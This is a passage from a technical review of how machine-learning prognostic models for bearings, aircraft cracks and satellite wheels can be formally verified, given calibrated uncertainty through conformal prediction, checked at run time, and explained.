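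The proofs cover only small regions around the 1,000 points. If all 1,000 had passed and were independent samples of normal operation, the 3/n rule would give 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.3% of points in similar operation are unstable. This would combine formal proof with a statistical argument, which would no longer apply if operating conditions changed.

The stability requirement may also be too strict. Suppose two loads push a part in opposite directions, contributing stresses of 100 and −80, for a total of 20. If the first load rises by 5% and the second falls by 5%, the correct total becomes 105 − 76 = 29, an increase of 45%. A network that calculated this perfectly would fail the test. Ducoffe and colleagues recognise that looser limits may be necessary. Developers should check whether the physical system would meet the requirement before trying to make a network more stable.

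### Using physics to choose and prove properties

Physics can suggest properties that matter more than general stability. For example, a component with a larger crack should not have a longer remaining life, all else being equal. Ducoffe (2024), in *Robustness Verification*, lists such monotonicity in selected inputs among the requirements for networks that stand in for simulations. An engineer must still decide which inputs the requirement applies to and over what range.

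Physics can also help to bound the error in a prediction. *Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods* (Clavière, 2025) presents a newer Collins method for doing this. The method divides the input space into regions and tries to prove that the network's error stays below a limit throughout each one. Where a proof fails, it obtains more data and divides the region further. Collins demonstrated the method on an avionics function, and it is intended for networks with few inputs and clear limits on each.

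This could work in prognostics for the crack in the fuselage panel. Suppose a network estimates the number of flights left from crack length and stress range, and must never exceed the Paris' law estimate by more than 3,000 flights. One region might cover cracks of 5.0 to 5.2 mm and stress ranges of 100 to 102 MPa. In this region, Paris' law gives the shortest life, about 31,800 flights, for the longest crack and largest stress range. If a verifier proves that the network never predicts more than 34,500 flights there, the overestimate cannot exceed 2,700 flights, so the region passes.

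This calculation needs only one corner of the region because life under Paris' law always falls as crack length or stress rises. But the proof shows only that the network agrees with Paris' law, so it would remain valid even if corrosion made the real crack grow faster than the law predicts. Engineers have no trusted formula to compare with most learned RUL models. If they had one, they might not need the network, except perhaps to save computing time.

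The method also becomes impractical as inputs are added. Dividing each of two inputs into 50 ranges gives 2,500 regions, while dividing each of 400 inputs into just two ranges gives about 10¹²⁰. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) therefore proposes that the first learned components in critical functions should have only a few simple inputs with known limits.

Engineers can sometimes avoid a difficult proof by designing the model so that the property always holds. For example, a rule placed after the network could cap predicted RUL at 75 hours whenever vibration exceeds 3. Non-negative weights can guarantee monotonicity, but they may exclude good models. A ReLU network with only non-negative weights can bend its curve in just one direction, so it could not reproduce the two-unit example, which is monotonic but first steepens and then flattens. Training a more flexible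 network and verifying it afterwards would allow such models, but the trained network might not pass verification.

Formal verification can also check a model structure that engineers think is safe. In Nascimento and Viana's crack model, a small network estimates the stress intensity range, which must be positive for the crack to grow properly. The network has only two inputs, so a verifier might be able to prove that its output is positive for every crack length and stress range in the intended domain.

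### A satellite fault classifier

Using physics can make a neural network easier to verify but the complete system harder to verify. Longuet, Elouazzani and colleagues at Thales and KTH, a Swedish university, studied this problem in *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* (2025). Their system classifies the type and urgency of faults in a satellite's reaction wheels, the spinning disks that control which way the satellite points. It does not report remaining useful life (RUL).

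The software first fits a physical equation that separates friction between solid surfaces from friction caused by the lubricant. It then counts changes in the solid friction by size, and two networks use the resulting histograms to recognise two of the four fault types, C and D. Because the physical calculations have already extracted the useful information, each network needs only ten hidden ReLU units, few enough for the SMT-based verifier Marabou to answer every query.

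However, no available tool could verify the calculations that produced the histograms. The team instead disturbed each recording ten times, drew an envelope around the resulting histograms and used Marabou to check every histogram inside it. Real noise could still produce a histogram outside the envelope, so the proofs don't cover the whole system.

In one case, the envelope for Gaussian noise scaled to 0.5% of the signal's amplitude contained a counterexample, in which the model classified a fault of the lowest urgency one level higher. Rescaling a signal by more than 2% strongly affected the classifications. Detection was more robust when the team ignored urgency, but the remaining errors under rescaling were more often missed faults than false alarms.

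Longuet and colleagues also proved results for larger regions not tied to individual recordings. For fault C, they found conditions under which the network always reports no fault, the lowest urgency or the highest urgency. They found no such conditions for the middle urgency or for any class of fault D. A guaranteed report of "no fault" also carries a risk, because the network would miss any real fault that produced a histogram in that region.

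### When the verifier is wrong or too slow

A proof is only as reliable as the program that produces it. In the main track of the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 problems and had one result that the organisers counted as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. NeuralSAT, which finished fourth of 13 tools, had 94 such results. Vibecheck, written with AI coding assistance, came second and had none.

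Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so a network very close to a limit may behave differently in service. Ladner and colleagues describe stricter checks on counterexamples but acknowledge that the most borderline cases still depend on how the software performs its calculations. A safety margin or a second verifier would help. In the longer term, the organisers want verifiers to produce proofs that separate programs can check.

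Even the best verification tools can still fail on larger networks. On six image classifiers trained to be easier to verify, α,β-CROWN failed to settle 2,994 of 60,000 problems within the limit of 1,000 seconds per problem. The failure rate reached 14% for one of the wider networks. Image classifiers have more inputs than most prognostic models, but a model that uses raw vibration data could have tens of thousands of inputs for each second of recording.

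### What a proof is worth

Stability is worth proving only for a model that already predicts well, because a poor model can also be stable. A network that always predicts 100 hours is perfectly stable, and its prediction never rises with vibration, so it passes both tests despite being useless. In the Airbus results, a network trained for only two epochs was as stable as one trained for 500.

Stability can even be harmful if it makes the network ignore a real warning as noise. Suppose engineers prove that changing a healthy bearing's readings by up to 5% hardly affects its predicted RUL. If a cracked cage initially changes the readings by only 3%, the proof guarantees that the network will barely respond. A later, more severe crack may change the readings by much more than 5%, which the proof doesn't cover. Proofs about small disturbances to known data are therefore a poor substitute for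 examples of a new failure mode.

A proved property can also be physically wrong. When vibration falls from 5 to 3, the two-unit network raises its prediction from 30 to 70 hours, as the monotonicity proof guarantees. But vibration can fall because the edges of a pit have worn smooth while the damage continues to grow, and the higher prediction is then wrong.

Supporters of formal verification can reply that a proof can be useful without establishing complete safety. The 75-hour property rules out a model that always predicts 100 hours, and any other model that predicts a long life at high vibration. In a model with 400 inputs, proving a similar property could guarantee that no combination of the other 399 readings overrides a clear warning from one sensor. No practical number of tests could check all those combinations.

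This reply is convincing when the property describes a specific hazard. In the bearing monitor's assurance case, engineers could try to prove that the model never predicts a long life when a disconnected sensor sends zeros, whatever the other sensors report. A proof would directly support the claim that lost data never look like a healthy bearing. Engineers would still need roughly 1,400 faults to support the claimed miss rate, because the proof provides no evidence about how often a failing bearing produces readings that the model can recognise.

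## Can a model report when its prediction should not be trusted?

A model can estimate how much noise and scarce data affect its predictions, but it cannot reliably detect when its assumptions are false. Developers can use a model's past errors to correct its overconfidence, provided they have data from enough failed units and those units failed in conditions similar to service. A separate run-time check can catch some of the remaining errors, but its miss rate is hard to measure.

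### Noise, scarce data and wrong assumptions

*Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (Nemani, Biggio and colleagues, 2023) explains prediction intervals with the example of a model that predicts a bearing has 120 weeks left, plus or minus 15, with 95% confidence. If such intervals are well calibrated, about 95% of them contain the true remaining useful life (RUL).

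The fuselage crack from earlier sections shows what such an interval can leave out. At a stress range of 100 MPa, Paris' law gives a 5 mm crack 34,700 flights. Three kinds of error could affect that figure:

- **Noise.** If an inspector can measure the crack only to within 0.5 mm, the calculated life could be anywhere from 32,300 to 37,400 flights. Studying other cracks would not narrow this range.
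- **Scarce data.** If a few laboratory tests leave the growth constant C uncertain by 10%, the life is uncertain by about 3,500 flights. Four times as many tests would roughly halve this uncertainty.
- **A wrong model.** In the earlier example of an aircraft at a coastal base, salt corrosion halved the crack's true life but not the predicted one. More laboratory tests in dry air would make the engineer more confident in the wrong answer.

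Researchers usually call uncertainty from noise aleatory. *Probabilistic forecasting of wind turbine remaining useful life using conformalised quantile regression* (Eftekhari Milani, Zappalá and colleagues, 2026) classes uncertainty from both scarce data and simplifying assumptions as epistemic, meaning that it comes from a lack of knowledge. For safety, it is better to separate these two sources, because most methods estimate only the uncertainty from scarce data.

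### How models estimate uncertainty

An ensemble is a group of networks trained separately, often from different random starting points. Each network can predict a remaining life and the noise around it. Suppose two networks predict 100 and 120 hours, each with a standard deviation of 10 hours. The noise contributes a variance of 100, and the disagreement between the networks contributes another 100. The combined prediction is 110 hours with a standard deviation of √200, or about 14 hours.

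A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution for each weight instead of a single value. Software draws many sets of weights and measures how much the predictions vary. Monte Carlo dropout approximates this with less computation by switching off random neurons each time the network makes a prediction.

A Gaussian process predicts from the known examples most similar to the new one, and its uncertainty grows with distance from them. With one noise-free example at distance d, the variance is

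1 − exp(−d²/ℓ²),

as a fraction of the variance before any data, where ℓ sets how quickly similarity fades. The fraction is zero at the example itself, 63% at distance ℓ and 98% at 2ℓ. The actual remaining lives do not appear in this formula, so once the developer has fixed ℓ, a surprising outcome cannot widen the interval.

All three methods can fail on the corroding crack. Suppose developers train them only on inland aircraft, with crack length and stress as the inputs. When an aircraft moves to the coast, its inputs still resemble the training data. The networks in the ensemble all predict about 34,700 flights, and so do the different sets of weights in the Bayesian network. The Gaussian process gives a narrow interval because its training data contain many similar examples. All three methods treat growth as depending only on crack length and stress, and nothing in the training data contradicts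 this.

Uncertainty estimates can also be poor without such a dramatic change. For the bearing model with a monotonicity penalty, Wang and colleagues made 50 predictions at each time step with dropout switched on. The resulting 95% intervals contained the true value only 48% of the time. Eftekhari Milani and colleagues cite a Bayesian network for gearbox pumps whose 97.5% intervals contained the true value about 73% of the time. They also cite a physics-informed ensemble for bearings whose coverage nobody had assessed.

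The Gaussian process that Zhang and colleagues used for aircraft compressors did much better. Its 95% intervals covered 93.2%, 97.1% and 94.8% of the test readings in three scenarios, and they narrowed as each compressor neared removal. Zhang and colleagues suggest removing a compressor when the lower end of the interval reaches a safety threshold. However, each figure comes from many readings of a single compressor, so the evidence covers only three compressors.

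### Turning past errors into a guarantee

Split conformal prediction is a way to correct intervals from any model, without assuming that its errors follow a particular distribution. Developers train the model on some units and keep n other failed units for calibration. They measure the model's error on each calibration unit and sort the errors from smallest to largest. For a chance α of being wrong, the limit is the error at position

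(n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

Developers use absolute errors to set an interval around the prediction. For safety, they can instead set a lower limit on remaining life, using the amount by which each prediction was too long.

Suppose a model made one prediction for each of nine bearings at the first alarm. The errors, predicted minus true life, were −30, −22, −15, −8, 0, 6, 14, 25 and 40 minutes. For 90% coverage, the position in this list is 10 × 0.9 = 9, so the error limit is 40 minutes. If the model predicts 120 minutes for a tenth bearing, the lower limit on its life is 80 minutes. For 95% coverage, the position is 9.5, which rounds up to 10. The method gives no finite limit in this case because there are only nine errors.

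The guarantee comes from ranking the errors. If the new bearing is just like the nine calibration bearings, each of the ten is equally likely to have the largest error, so the new bearing's error has at most a one in ten chance of exceeding all the others. In general, a finite interval with a miss probability of at most α needs at least 1/α − 1 calibration bearings.

| Coverage | Failed units needed for a finite interval |
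|---|---|
| 80% | 4 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 95% | 19 |
| 99% | 99 |
| 99.9% | 999 |

These minimums are lower than the numbers from the 3/n rule because the guarantee is weaker. It applies to marginal coverage, which is an average over all the calibration sets that developers might have collected. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) describes the guarantee as conservative because this average is at least the desired level, but coverage with a single calibration set can be lower. With nine bearings, the chance that the true coverage of a 90% limit is below 80% is 0.8⁹, or 13%.

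The difference matters for the bearing monitor's assurance case, which allows a miss rate of 0.22%. About 454 failed bearings would be enough to set a conformal limit at that level, but there would be a 37% chance that the true miss rate was higher. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 1,400 bearings, the same number as before.

Measured coverage is also uncertain. *A Certifiable Machine Learning-Based Pipeline to Predict Fatigue Life of Aircraft Structures* (2025) reports that its 95% intervals covered 95.24% of test cases, with a confidence range from 88.25% to 98.69%. The true miss rate could therefore be as high as 11.75% within that range, more than twice the intended 5%.

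### Why a thousand readings can count as one

As in testing, readings from one failing bearing do not count as separate samples, because unusually fast wear can make every prediction of that bearing's remaining life too long.

*Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (2023) introduced hierarchical conformal prediction, which handles repeated measurements by treating each unit as a group. According to *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (2026), the method raises the required level by (1 − α)/K when there are K calibration groups. For a 90% interval and nine bearings, the level becomes 90% + 10% = 100%, so the limit is the largest error in the whole calibration set. With eight bearings, the level exceeds 100% and no finite interval exists, so the minimum is again nine bearings, no matter how many readings each one supplies.

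Published tests often fall short of these numbers. Eftekhari Milani and colleagues studied six wind turbines in Texas whose gearbox bearings had failed. They tested their model on each turbine in turn, after training it on three of the others and calibrating its 80% intervals on the remaining two. If each turbine counts as one calibration unit, an 80% interval needs four. The benchmark in the table is an earlier conformal model that predicts RUL directly from the sensor data.

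| Turbine | Life in days | Coverage | Average interval width in days | Benchmark coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,145 | 80% | 580 | 94% |
| 2 | 1,587 | 93% | 632 | 92% |
| 3 | 1,603 | 88% | 751 | 91% |
| 4 | 1,608 | 86% | 586 | 87% |
| 5 | 1,147 | 94% | 599 | 98% |
| 6 | 734 | 76% | 830 | 45% |

Coverage was worst on turbine 6, which failed much earlier than the rest. An operator would most need a warning for a turbine like this, but the average interval was longer than the turbine's entire life. A referee for *Wind Energy Science* objected that overlapping records from one turbine are strongly dependent, and asked what counted as one calibration observation.

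The same method did better on simulated FD001 engines. It was calibrated on ten engines, just enough for a 90% interval. The intervals covered 92% of the test readings and averaged 43 cycles wide, on a scale capped at 125 cycles.

Wang and colleagues had at most ten bearings for training, validation and calibration combined, while a 95% interval needs 19 for calibration alone, so they calibrated on pooled time steps instead of whole bearings. Calibration raised average coverage from 48% to 94%, but coverage was only 78% on one bearing and 81% on another. It also increased the average interval width from 0.21 to 0.74, on a scale where RUL falls from 1 to 0. A fixed interval from 0.025 to 0.975 would cover 95% of a steady decline without using any sensor data, and the calibrated intervals were only about a fifth narrower than that.

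### Coverage near failure

Average coverage can hide the most dangerous errors. An interval that contains the true RUL throughout the first 90% of a bearing's life but never in the last 10% has 90% coverage, yet it would mislead the operator just before every failure.

Checking each reading separately is also a problem, because an operator needs the lower limit to hold every time a mechanic relies on it. Bùi makes this point about a hydraulic system monitor that assesses four components over ten cycles. If the 40 assessments were independent and each had 95% coverage, all 40 would be right only 13% of the time. Bùi therefore calibrates on the largest error in each block of ten cycles. For a bearing, developers could use the largest overestimate in its whole record, which gives one number per bearing.

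Coverage can also differ between operating conditions. Yang, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Empirical Calibration and Conditional-Reliability Diagnostics for Bearing RUL Prediction under Operating-Regime Shift*, tested ten bearings under changing loads and speeds. Their 90% intervals contained the true remaining life in 90.0% of cases overall, but in only 66.6% at low load and high speed. Calibrating separately for each operating regime raised that figure to 94.1%. Yang and colleagues devised this correction after seeing the results, so they treat it only as a reason for a future test.

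Mondrian conformal prediction calibrates each group separately. *Distribution-Free Conformal Prediction for Steel Fatigue Strength* (2026) tested it on steel with a 90% coverage target. The Mondrian intervals contained the true value in 93.0% of cases and averaged 106.5 MPa wide, compared with 91.8% and 97.9 MPa for ordinary split conformal prediction. Uncalibrated quantile regression, which estimates the ends of the interval directly, had the widest intervals at 156.6 MPa but covered only 76.5% of cases, so wide intervals do not necessarily reach the target coverage.

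Each group needs its own failed units, so five operating regimes would need at least 45 failed units for 90% intervals. Grouping also cannot fully protect units near failure, because the operator doesn't know which ones they are. Developers can calibrate separately for bearings with a short predicted life, but the most dangerous bearing, one about to fail despite a long predicted life, would be in the wrong group.

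### When service differs from calibration

The conformal guarantee assumes that calibration units and units in service are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change the probability of any set of results. *A comparative study of conformal prediction methods for valid uncertainty quantification* (2024) calls this a strong condition. It can be violated when units in service run on a new route, come from a new supplier or develop a new failure mode.

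Weighted conformal prediction can help if the mix of inputs changes but nothing else does. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) weights each calibration error by how much more common its inputs are in service than in calibration. Suppose 10 of 100 calibration bearings ran at high load, but half of those in service will. Each high-load error then gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and each low-load error gets a weight of 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56.

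The weights on the recorded errors add up to 100. For a new high-load bearing, the method must reserve a further weight of 5 for an error larger than any recorded, which is 5/105 or 4.8% of the total. The highest confidence level at which the method can give a finite interval therefore falls from 99% to about 95%. The weights also cannot correct for corrosion, because it changes how long a bearing lasts at the same crack length and stress.

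Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, give more weight to data that developers expect to resemble the new case, such as recent data. This loses less coverage under drift than the ordinary method and keeps the full guarantee if the data are exchangeable. *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (2023) instead gives a guarantee for whole trajectories, but it requires someone to state in advance how far service data can differ from calibration data. A developer would struggle to justify such a limit for faults that have never occurred.

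Adaptive conformal inference adjusts the intervals as results arrive. *OmniST* (2026), which forecasts readings at new sensor locations, gives the update as

α(t + 1) = α(t) + γ[α − err(t)],

where err(t) is 1 if the interval missed and 0 otherwise. With a target α of 0.10 and γ of 0.05, a miss lowers α(t) from 0.10 to 0.055, which widens the next interval. Each success raises it by 0.005, so nine successes cancel one miss and the long-run miss rate approaches 10%. This works without exchangeability, but the intervals become wider.

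The method is poorly suited to RUL because it needs to know whether each prediction was right. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) describes the true value as arriving after a delay, for example at the next step. But the true RUL is known only when the part fails, and is never known if a mechanic removes the part first. A fleet operator who replaces bearings early would have almost no true RUL values to compare with the predictions.

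Adaptation can fail even when results arrive promptly. *Doubly Robust Adaptive Conformal Inference for Causal Effects Under Temporal Dependence* (2026) reports simulations in which successive data points were strongly dependent and the inputs shifted halfway through. Split conformal prediction lost 29.4 percentage points of coverage. In the basic adaptive methods, α(t) reached its lower limit in every run, so the intervals could not widen enough to recover.

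### Measuring distance from the training data

Razzaq and Zhao (2026), in *Developing Distance-Aware Physics-Constrained Probabilistic Frameworks for Industrial Prognostics*, try to make uncertainty grow when sensor readings are unfamiliar. An ordinary network can map two very different readings to almost the same internal values, which makes an unfamiliar reading look familiar. Their method limits the size of each layer's weights so that the network roughly preserves the distances between readings.

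The limit can be very rough. If each of five layers may change distances by up to 50%, two readings that start one unit apart could end up between 0.03 and 7.6 units apart.

Razzaq and Zhao built two versions of their model, one with a Gaussian process as its last layer and one that predicts the parameters of a distribution. Both had a penalty for violating equations for bearing fatigue, wear and lubrication. They trained on four PRONOSTIA bearings and tested on another that ran at the same load and speed. The correlation between uncertainty and distance from the training data was 0.41 for the Gaussian process version and 0.47 for the distribution version, so distance explained about a fifth of the variation in uncertainty. On a bearing from a different laboratory, the distribution version's correlation was 0.12.

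In this experiment, removing the physics raised the mean squared error of the Gaussian process version from 0.012 to 0.92. But an ensemble of 30 networks with the same kind of physics penalty had the lowest error on the test bearing, 0.0012, compared with 0.0016 for the better of the two new models. Razzaq and Zhao give no distance correlation for the ensemble, so they do not show that their models track distance better than the ensemble does.

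Razzaq and Zhao also altered the test readings to cause errors. The model's uncertainty hardly grew, even under the largest changes. They interpret this as robustness, but it looks more like a failure, because the uncertainty is supposed to grow far from the training data. They report no interval coverage, so the experiment doesn't show whether an operator could rely on the stated uncertainty.

### A monotonic model that may only track time

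Oyebisi, in *Monotonic Latent Manifold Bayesian Inference for Robust Industrial Predictive Maintenance* (2026), combines a Bayesian network with a structural constraint on the failure probability z:

z(t) = z(t − 1) + r(t)[1 − z(t − 1)],

where r(t) lies between 0 and 1, so z can never fall. On synthetic data, the model had a 77% chance of ranking a failed time step above a healthy one. The seven competitors scored 45% to 52%, about the same as guessing. The model's calibration error, the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual failure rates, was only 0.034.

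These results are weaker than they appear. Oyebisi chose the start of each failure at random and labelled every later step as failed. Going by the paper's description of the data, the sensor readings do not depend on when the failure starts. But later steps are more likely to be labelled failed, so any score that rises steadily over time has an advantage. If the starting points were evenly spread, elapsed time alone would score between 67% and 83%. With strong sensor noise added, the model scored slightly higher, at 79%, which suggests that it made little use of the sensors.

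A low calibration error doesn't rule this out, because a model that always predicted the average failure rate would be perfectly calibrated. The Brier score, the mean squared difference between predicted probability and outcome, is more revealing. Lower is better, and the monotonic model's 0.0987 was the worst in the comparison, worse even than a dummy classifier's 0.0967.

### Run-time checks and the return to inspection

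A model's own uncertainty estimate can be wrong, so developers can add checks that run alongside the model. Dai and colleagues recommend that learned equation solvers detect inputs outside their intended range and test whether each answer is physically feasible. A failed check should trigger a more careful calculation or a fallback. A bearing or crack monitor could use three kinds of check.

An out-of-domain detector compares current readings with those in the training data. It needs to measure how unusual the combination of readings is, because high speed and high load may each appear in the training data but never together. Separate limits on speed and load would miss this case.

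A physical residual measures how far the readings depart from a known law. Suppose a gearbox receives 1,000 kW, delivers 975 kW and normally sheds 25 kW as heat. If the cooling system starts removing 40 kW while the other readings stay the same, the energy balance is off by 15 kW. Either the gearbox or a sensor is faulty, and both are reasons not to trust the prediction. But if the power sensors are accurate only to 1%, each could be off by about 10 kW, so the check could easily miss a smaller discrepancy.

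The third kind of check compares the learned prediction with that of a simple physical model. For the fuselage crack, software could reject any predicted life more than 20% longer than the one Paris' law gives. This would catch a network that gave strange predictions at an unusual stress, but it would miss errors caused by corrosion, because both models would give the same wrong answer.

When a check fails, the operator goes back to scheduled inspection, which regulators usually want to keep available, but the next inspection may need to happen early. In the oil-debris example, a mechanic inspects the chip detector every 500 flight hours, and debris appears 300 hours before failure. If a check fails 400 hours after the last inspection, the bearing may already be close to failure, so the mechanic should inspect the detector immediately, then every 100 hours until engineers have found the cause.

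False alarms could remove the benefit of monitoring. If flights last two hours, there are 250 flights between 500-hour inspections. With a 1% false-alarm rate per flight, and assuming the alarms are independent, the chance of having no false alarm between inspections is only 8%. Raising that chance to 90% would require a rate of about 0.04%.

Detecting a shift in the data also doesn't show how much harm it does. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) examined eight supply-chain classification tasks during the COVID-19 pandemic. Standard detectors flagged a shift in all eight, but the loss of coverage ranged from less than 1% to more than 70%, and the detectors' readings were hardly any help in predicting which tasks would lose the most. A model's reliance on a single input was a better predictor. An operator who stopped using every flagged model would have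 been safe but would have discarded some that still worked.

### How often would the check itself fail?

Suppose a bearing model dangerously overestimates RUL for 2% of faults, and the run-time check fails to flag 10% of those cases. The combined miss rate is 0.02 × 0.10, or 0.2%, just below the 0.22% limit in the assurance case.

The 10% must refer to cases where the model is wrong. A check that misses 10% of unusual readings in general may do much worse on the faults that fool the model. If half of the model's errors come from faults that look healthy to both, the combined miss rate is

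0.01 + 0.01 × 0.10 = 1.1%,

or five times the limit.

Measuring directly how often the check misses model errors takes a lot of data. By the 3/n rule, testers need about 30 independent model errors, all caught, to show that the check misses fewer than 10%. If the model is wrong on 2% of faults, finding 30 errors would take about 1,500 faults, slightly more than the 1,400 needed to test the model and its check together.

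Developers can test some causes of error more cheaply, and without failed bearings, by disconnecting sensors, adding drift or running healthy machines at unusual loads. Yang and colleagues found that losing the raw vibration channels did more damage than any other disturbance they tested, so those channels are a good place to start. These tests cover only the causes that developers think of.

A check is more likely to fail independently of the model if it uses different sensors and different physics. For a model based on vibration, an oil-debris sensor is a better check than a second vibration model, although the model and the sensor could both miss a cracked bearing cage that shed little metal and barely changed the vibration.

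## What do explanations of a prognosis establish?

Explanations can expose some mistakes in a prognostic model, but they are weak evidence that its predictions are right. Researchers also use "interpretable" for three different claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The model's parameters have physical meaning | A learned constant is a property of the metal | An independent measurement of the same quantity |
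| An attribution method shows what drove a prediction | Exhaust temperature accounts for most of a short predicted life | Tests that change the inputs or the model and compare the results |
| Engineers make better decisions with the explanation | Mechanics find more failing bearings | A trial with engineers that includes cases where the model is wrong |

Salinas-Camus and colleagues combine physical meaning and explained predictions in one definition of interpretability, but a model can have one without the other. For example, a wear equation can contain a "material constant" with the wrong value, and an attribution can correctly show which sensors influenced a network whose weights have no physical meaning.

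In their 2026 review, Braun and colleagues found that interpretability was among the benefits researchers claimed most often and supported least. In several studies, researchers called a model interpretable merely because it contained physics. In others, they plotted the network's internal values, which formed a separate cluster for each fault. Such a plot shows that the network distinguishes the faults, but not how. A network that recognised each bearing by its mounting could produce equally neat clusters. One of the few exceptions was a bearing model by Z. Xu and colleagues (2024), whose internal values roughly matched known fault frequencies.

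### A material constant that hides a load error

Under a constant stress range, Paris' law of crack growth becomes

da/dN = C(Δσ)^m (πa)^(m/2).

C is meant to describe the metal and Δσ the load, but they affect the crack only through the product C(Δσ)^m. Measurements of crack length can therefore determine this product but not C and Δσ separately, however many we take.

Suppose the fuselage crack from earlier sections grows under a true stress range of 100 MPa, with m = 3 and a true C of 10⁻¹⁰. If the strain gauge reads 10% too low or too high, fitting the law to the crack's growth gives the wrong C.

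| Gauge reading | Fitted C | Predicted life of this panel | Predicted life of a second panel with an accurate gauge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 MPa | 1.37 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 34,700 flights | 25,300 flights |
| 100 MPa | 1.00 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 34,700 flights | 34,700 flights |
| 110 MPa | 0.75 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 34,700 flights | 46,200 flights |

All three fits give the right life for the panel that supplied the data. *Methods of Identifying Correlated Model Parameters with Noise in Prognostics* (Dong and Kim, 2021) explains that the wrong constant compensates for the wrong load as long as the load stays the same. Errors arise when an engineer treats C as a property of the metal and uses it elsewhere. If the first gauge read high, the second panel's predicted life would be 11,500 flights too long. If it read low, the high value of C might lead the engineer to suspect a bad batch of metal when the fault was in the gauge.

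Flying at different loads would not necessarily reveal the error. If the gauge always reads k times the true stress, a fitted constant of C/k^m cancels the error at every load. An error of a fixed size is easier to find. Suppose the gauge always reads 10 MPa too high, so that true stress ranges of 100 and 130 MPa appear as 110 and 140. The crack grows 1.3³, or about 2.2, times as fast at the higher load, which implies that m is ln 2.2/ln(140/110), or about 3.3. But the way growth speeds up as the crack lengthens still implies that m is 3, and the mismatch shows that something is wrong.

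To separate C from the load, engineers have to measure one of them without using the crack. They could calibrate the gauge against a known load on the ground, or cut test pieces from the same batch of metal and measure crack growth at a known stress in a laboratory.

C and m are easier to separate from each other, because m also determines how growth changes with crack length and load. Dong and Kim simulated noisy crack measurements using constants from laboratory tests on an aluminium alloy. Combining measurements from an early and a late stage of growth cut the standard deviation of the estimated m from 0.125 to 0.03, and combining measurements at two loads cut it from 0.3 to 0.05. However, they simulated the cracks with Paris' law itself, so they did not test what happens when the law is wrong.

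Bayesian methods can estimate C and the load separately even when the data cannot separate them, because they start from an assumed distribution for each. *On off-line and on-line Bayesian filtering for uncertainty quantification of structural deterioration* (2022) treats both as unknown. It assumes a stress range of 60 MPa, give or take 10, and a fairly precise value of C for any given m. Suppose m is 3.5, the starting length is known, and a crack grows twice as fast as expected. The most probable explanation under these assumptions is that the stress range is about 19% higher than expected and C about 10% higher. With a vaguer assumption about C and a tighter one about the load, the same method would attribute the faster growth mostly to the metal.

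### Learned parameters with physical names

Networks that estimate physical quantities have the same problem. *Integrated physics-informed learning and resonance process signature* (2025) models cracks in laser-fused alloys by predicting C, m and the stress intensity range ΔK. Many combinations of the three give the same growth rate, so an accurate prediction of crack length would not show that any of them was right. *A Hierarchical Bayesian Framework for Model-based Prognostics* (2026) takes the stress as given and infers C and m, so a gauge that read 10% low would raise its estimate of C.

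In Nascimento and Viana's crack model, C and m are fixed and a network estimates the load term ΔK, so an error in C would distort that estimate. If the true C were 30% higher than assumed, training would compensate by making ΔK about 7% too high.

A learned correction can make the parameters even harder to interpret. *Physics-informed solution reconstruction in elasticity and heat transfer* (2025) warns that adding a network to represent missing physics can leave the physical parameters undetermined, because the network has far more weights than there are measurements to constrain them. Dourado and Viana's model of fuselage cracks, which Braun and colleagues describe, adds a learned term for corrosion to a fatigue law. That term could also compensate for an error in the load, so a large value would not prove that the panel had corroded.

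A small training error does not show that a network's solution is correct either. In *Silent Failures in Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, McShannon and Dietrich (2026) deliberately put wrong parameters into the equations used for training. The networks satisfied these equations at least as well as networks trained on the correct equations satisfied theirs, but their solutions were wrong. This happened in five networks with 8,700 to 133,000 parameters.

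Better evidence comes from inspecting the real part. Chao, Hu and Liu (2025) used the discharge pressure of a piston pump to estimate the thickness of the fluid films between its moving parts. In a pump with naturally worn parts, the estimates correctly identified the valve plate and cylinder block as the worn pair. The test covered only one pump, but it compared a learned physical quantity with wear that an engineer could check.

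### How attribution methods divide up a prediction

An attribution method assigns each input a share of one prediction. Shapley values, which come from game theory, do this by adding the inputs in every possible order and averaging the change each one makes to the prediction.

Suppose a model predicts 100 remaining flights for an engine with normal readings. If we replace only the normal exhaust temperature with the engine's actual one, it predicts 80. If we replace only the vibration, it predicts 90, and if we replace both, it predicts 40. Replacing temperature first lowers the prediction by 20 flights, and replacing it second lowers it by 50, so temperature's share is the average, −35. Vibration's share is the average of −10 and −40, or −25. Together the shares account for the whole drop of 60 flights.

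The result depends on what counts as normal. If the reference engine already runs hot, temperature receives a smaller share. The number of combinations doubles with each input, so 20 inputs need more than a million predictions. SHAP, the most widely used software for this, therefore approximates the shares. LIME, another common tool, repeatedly makes small changes to the inputs and fits a simple model to the resulting predictions. Salinas-Camus and colleagues warn that SHAP's approximations can differ greatly from the exact values, and that the two tools can rank the same sensors differently. A mechanic doesn't know which part to open if one ranking points to the compressor and the other to the turbine.

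A saliency map shows how much the prediction would change if each reading changed very slightly. This can miss the cause of a prediction. The two-unit network described earlier predicts 100 hours at zero vibration and 30 hours at a reading of 5, but its slope there is only −10 hours per unit. Integrated gradients adds up the slopes along the path from a baseline to the actual reading. With a baseline of zero, it correctly attributes the whole 70-hour drop to vibration. Occlusion more directly replaces a small block of readings with a neutral value and records how much the prediction changes.

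Attention weights are the weights that a transformer, a type of neural network, uses to average information from different time steps. A large weight means that a time step counted heavily in one such average. It doesn't prove that the step affected the prediction, because later layers may discard most of what the step contributed.

### What happens when researchers test the attributions

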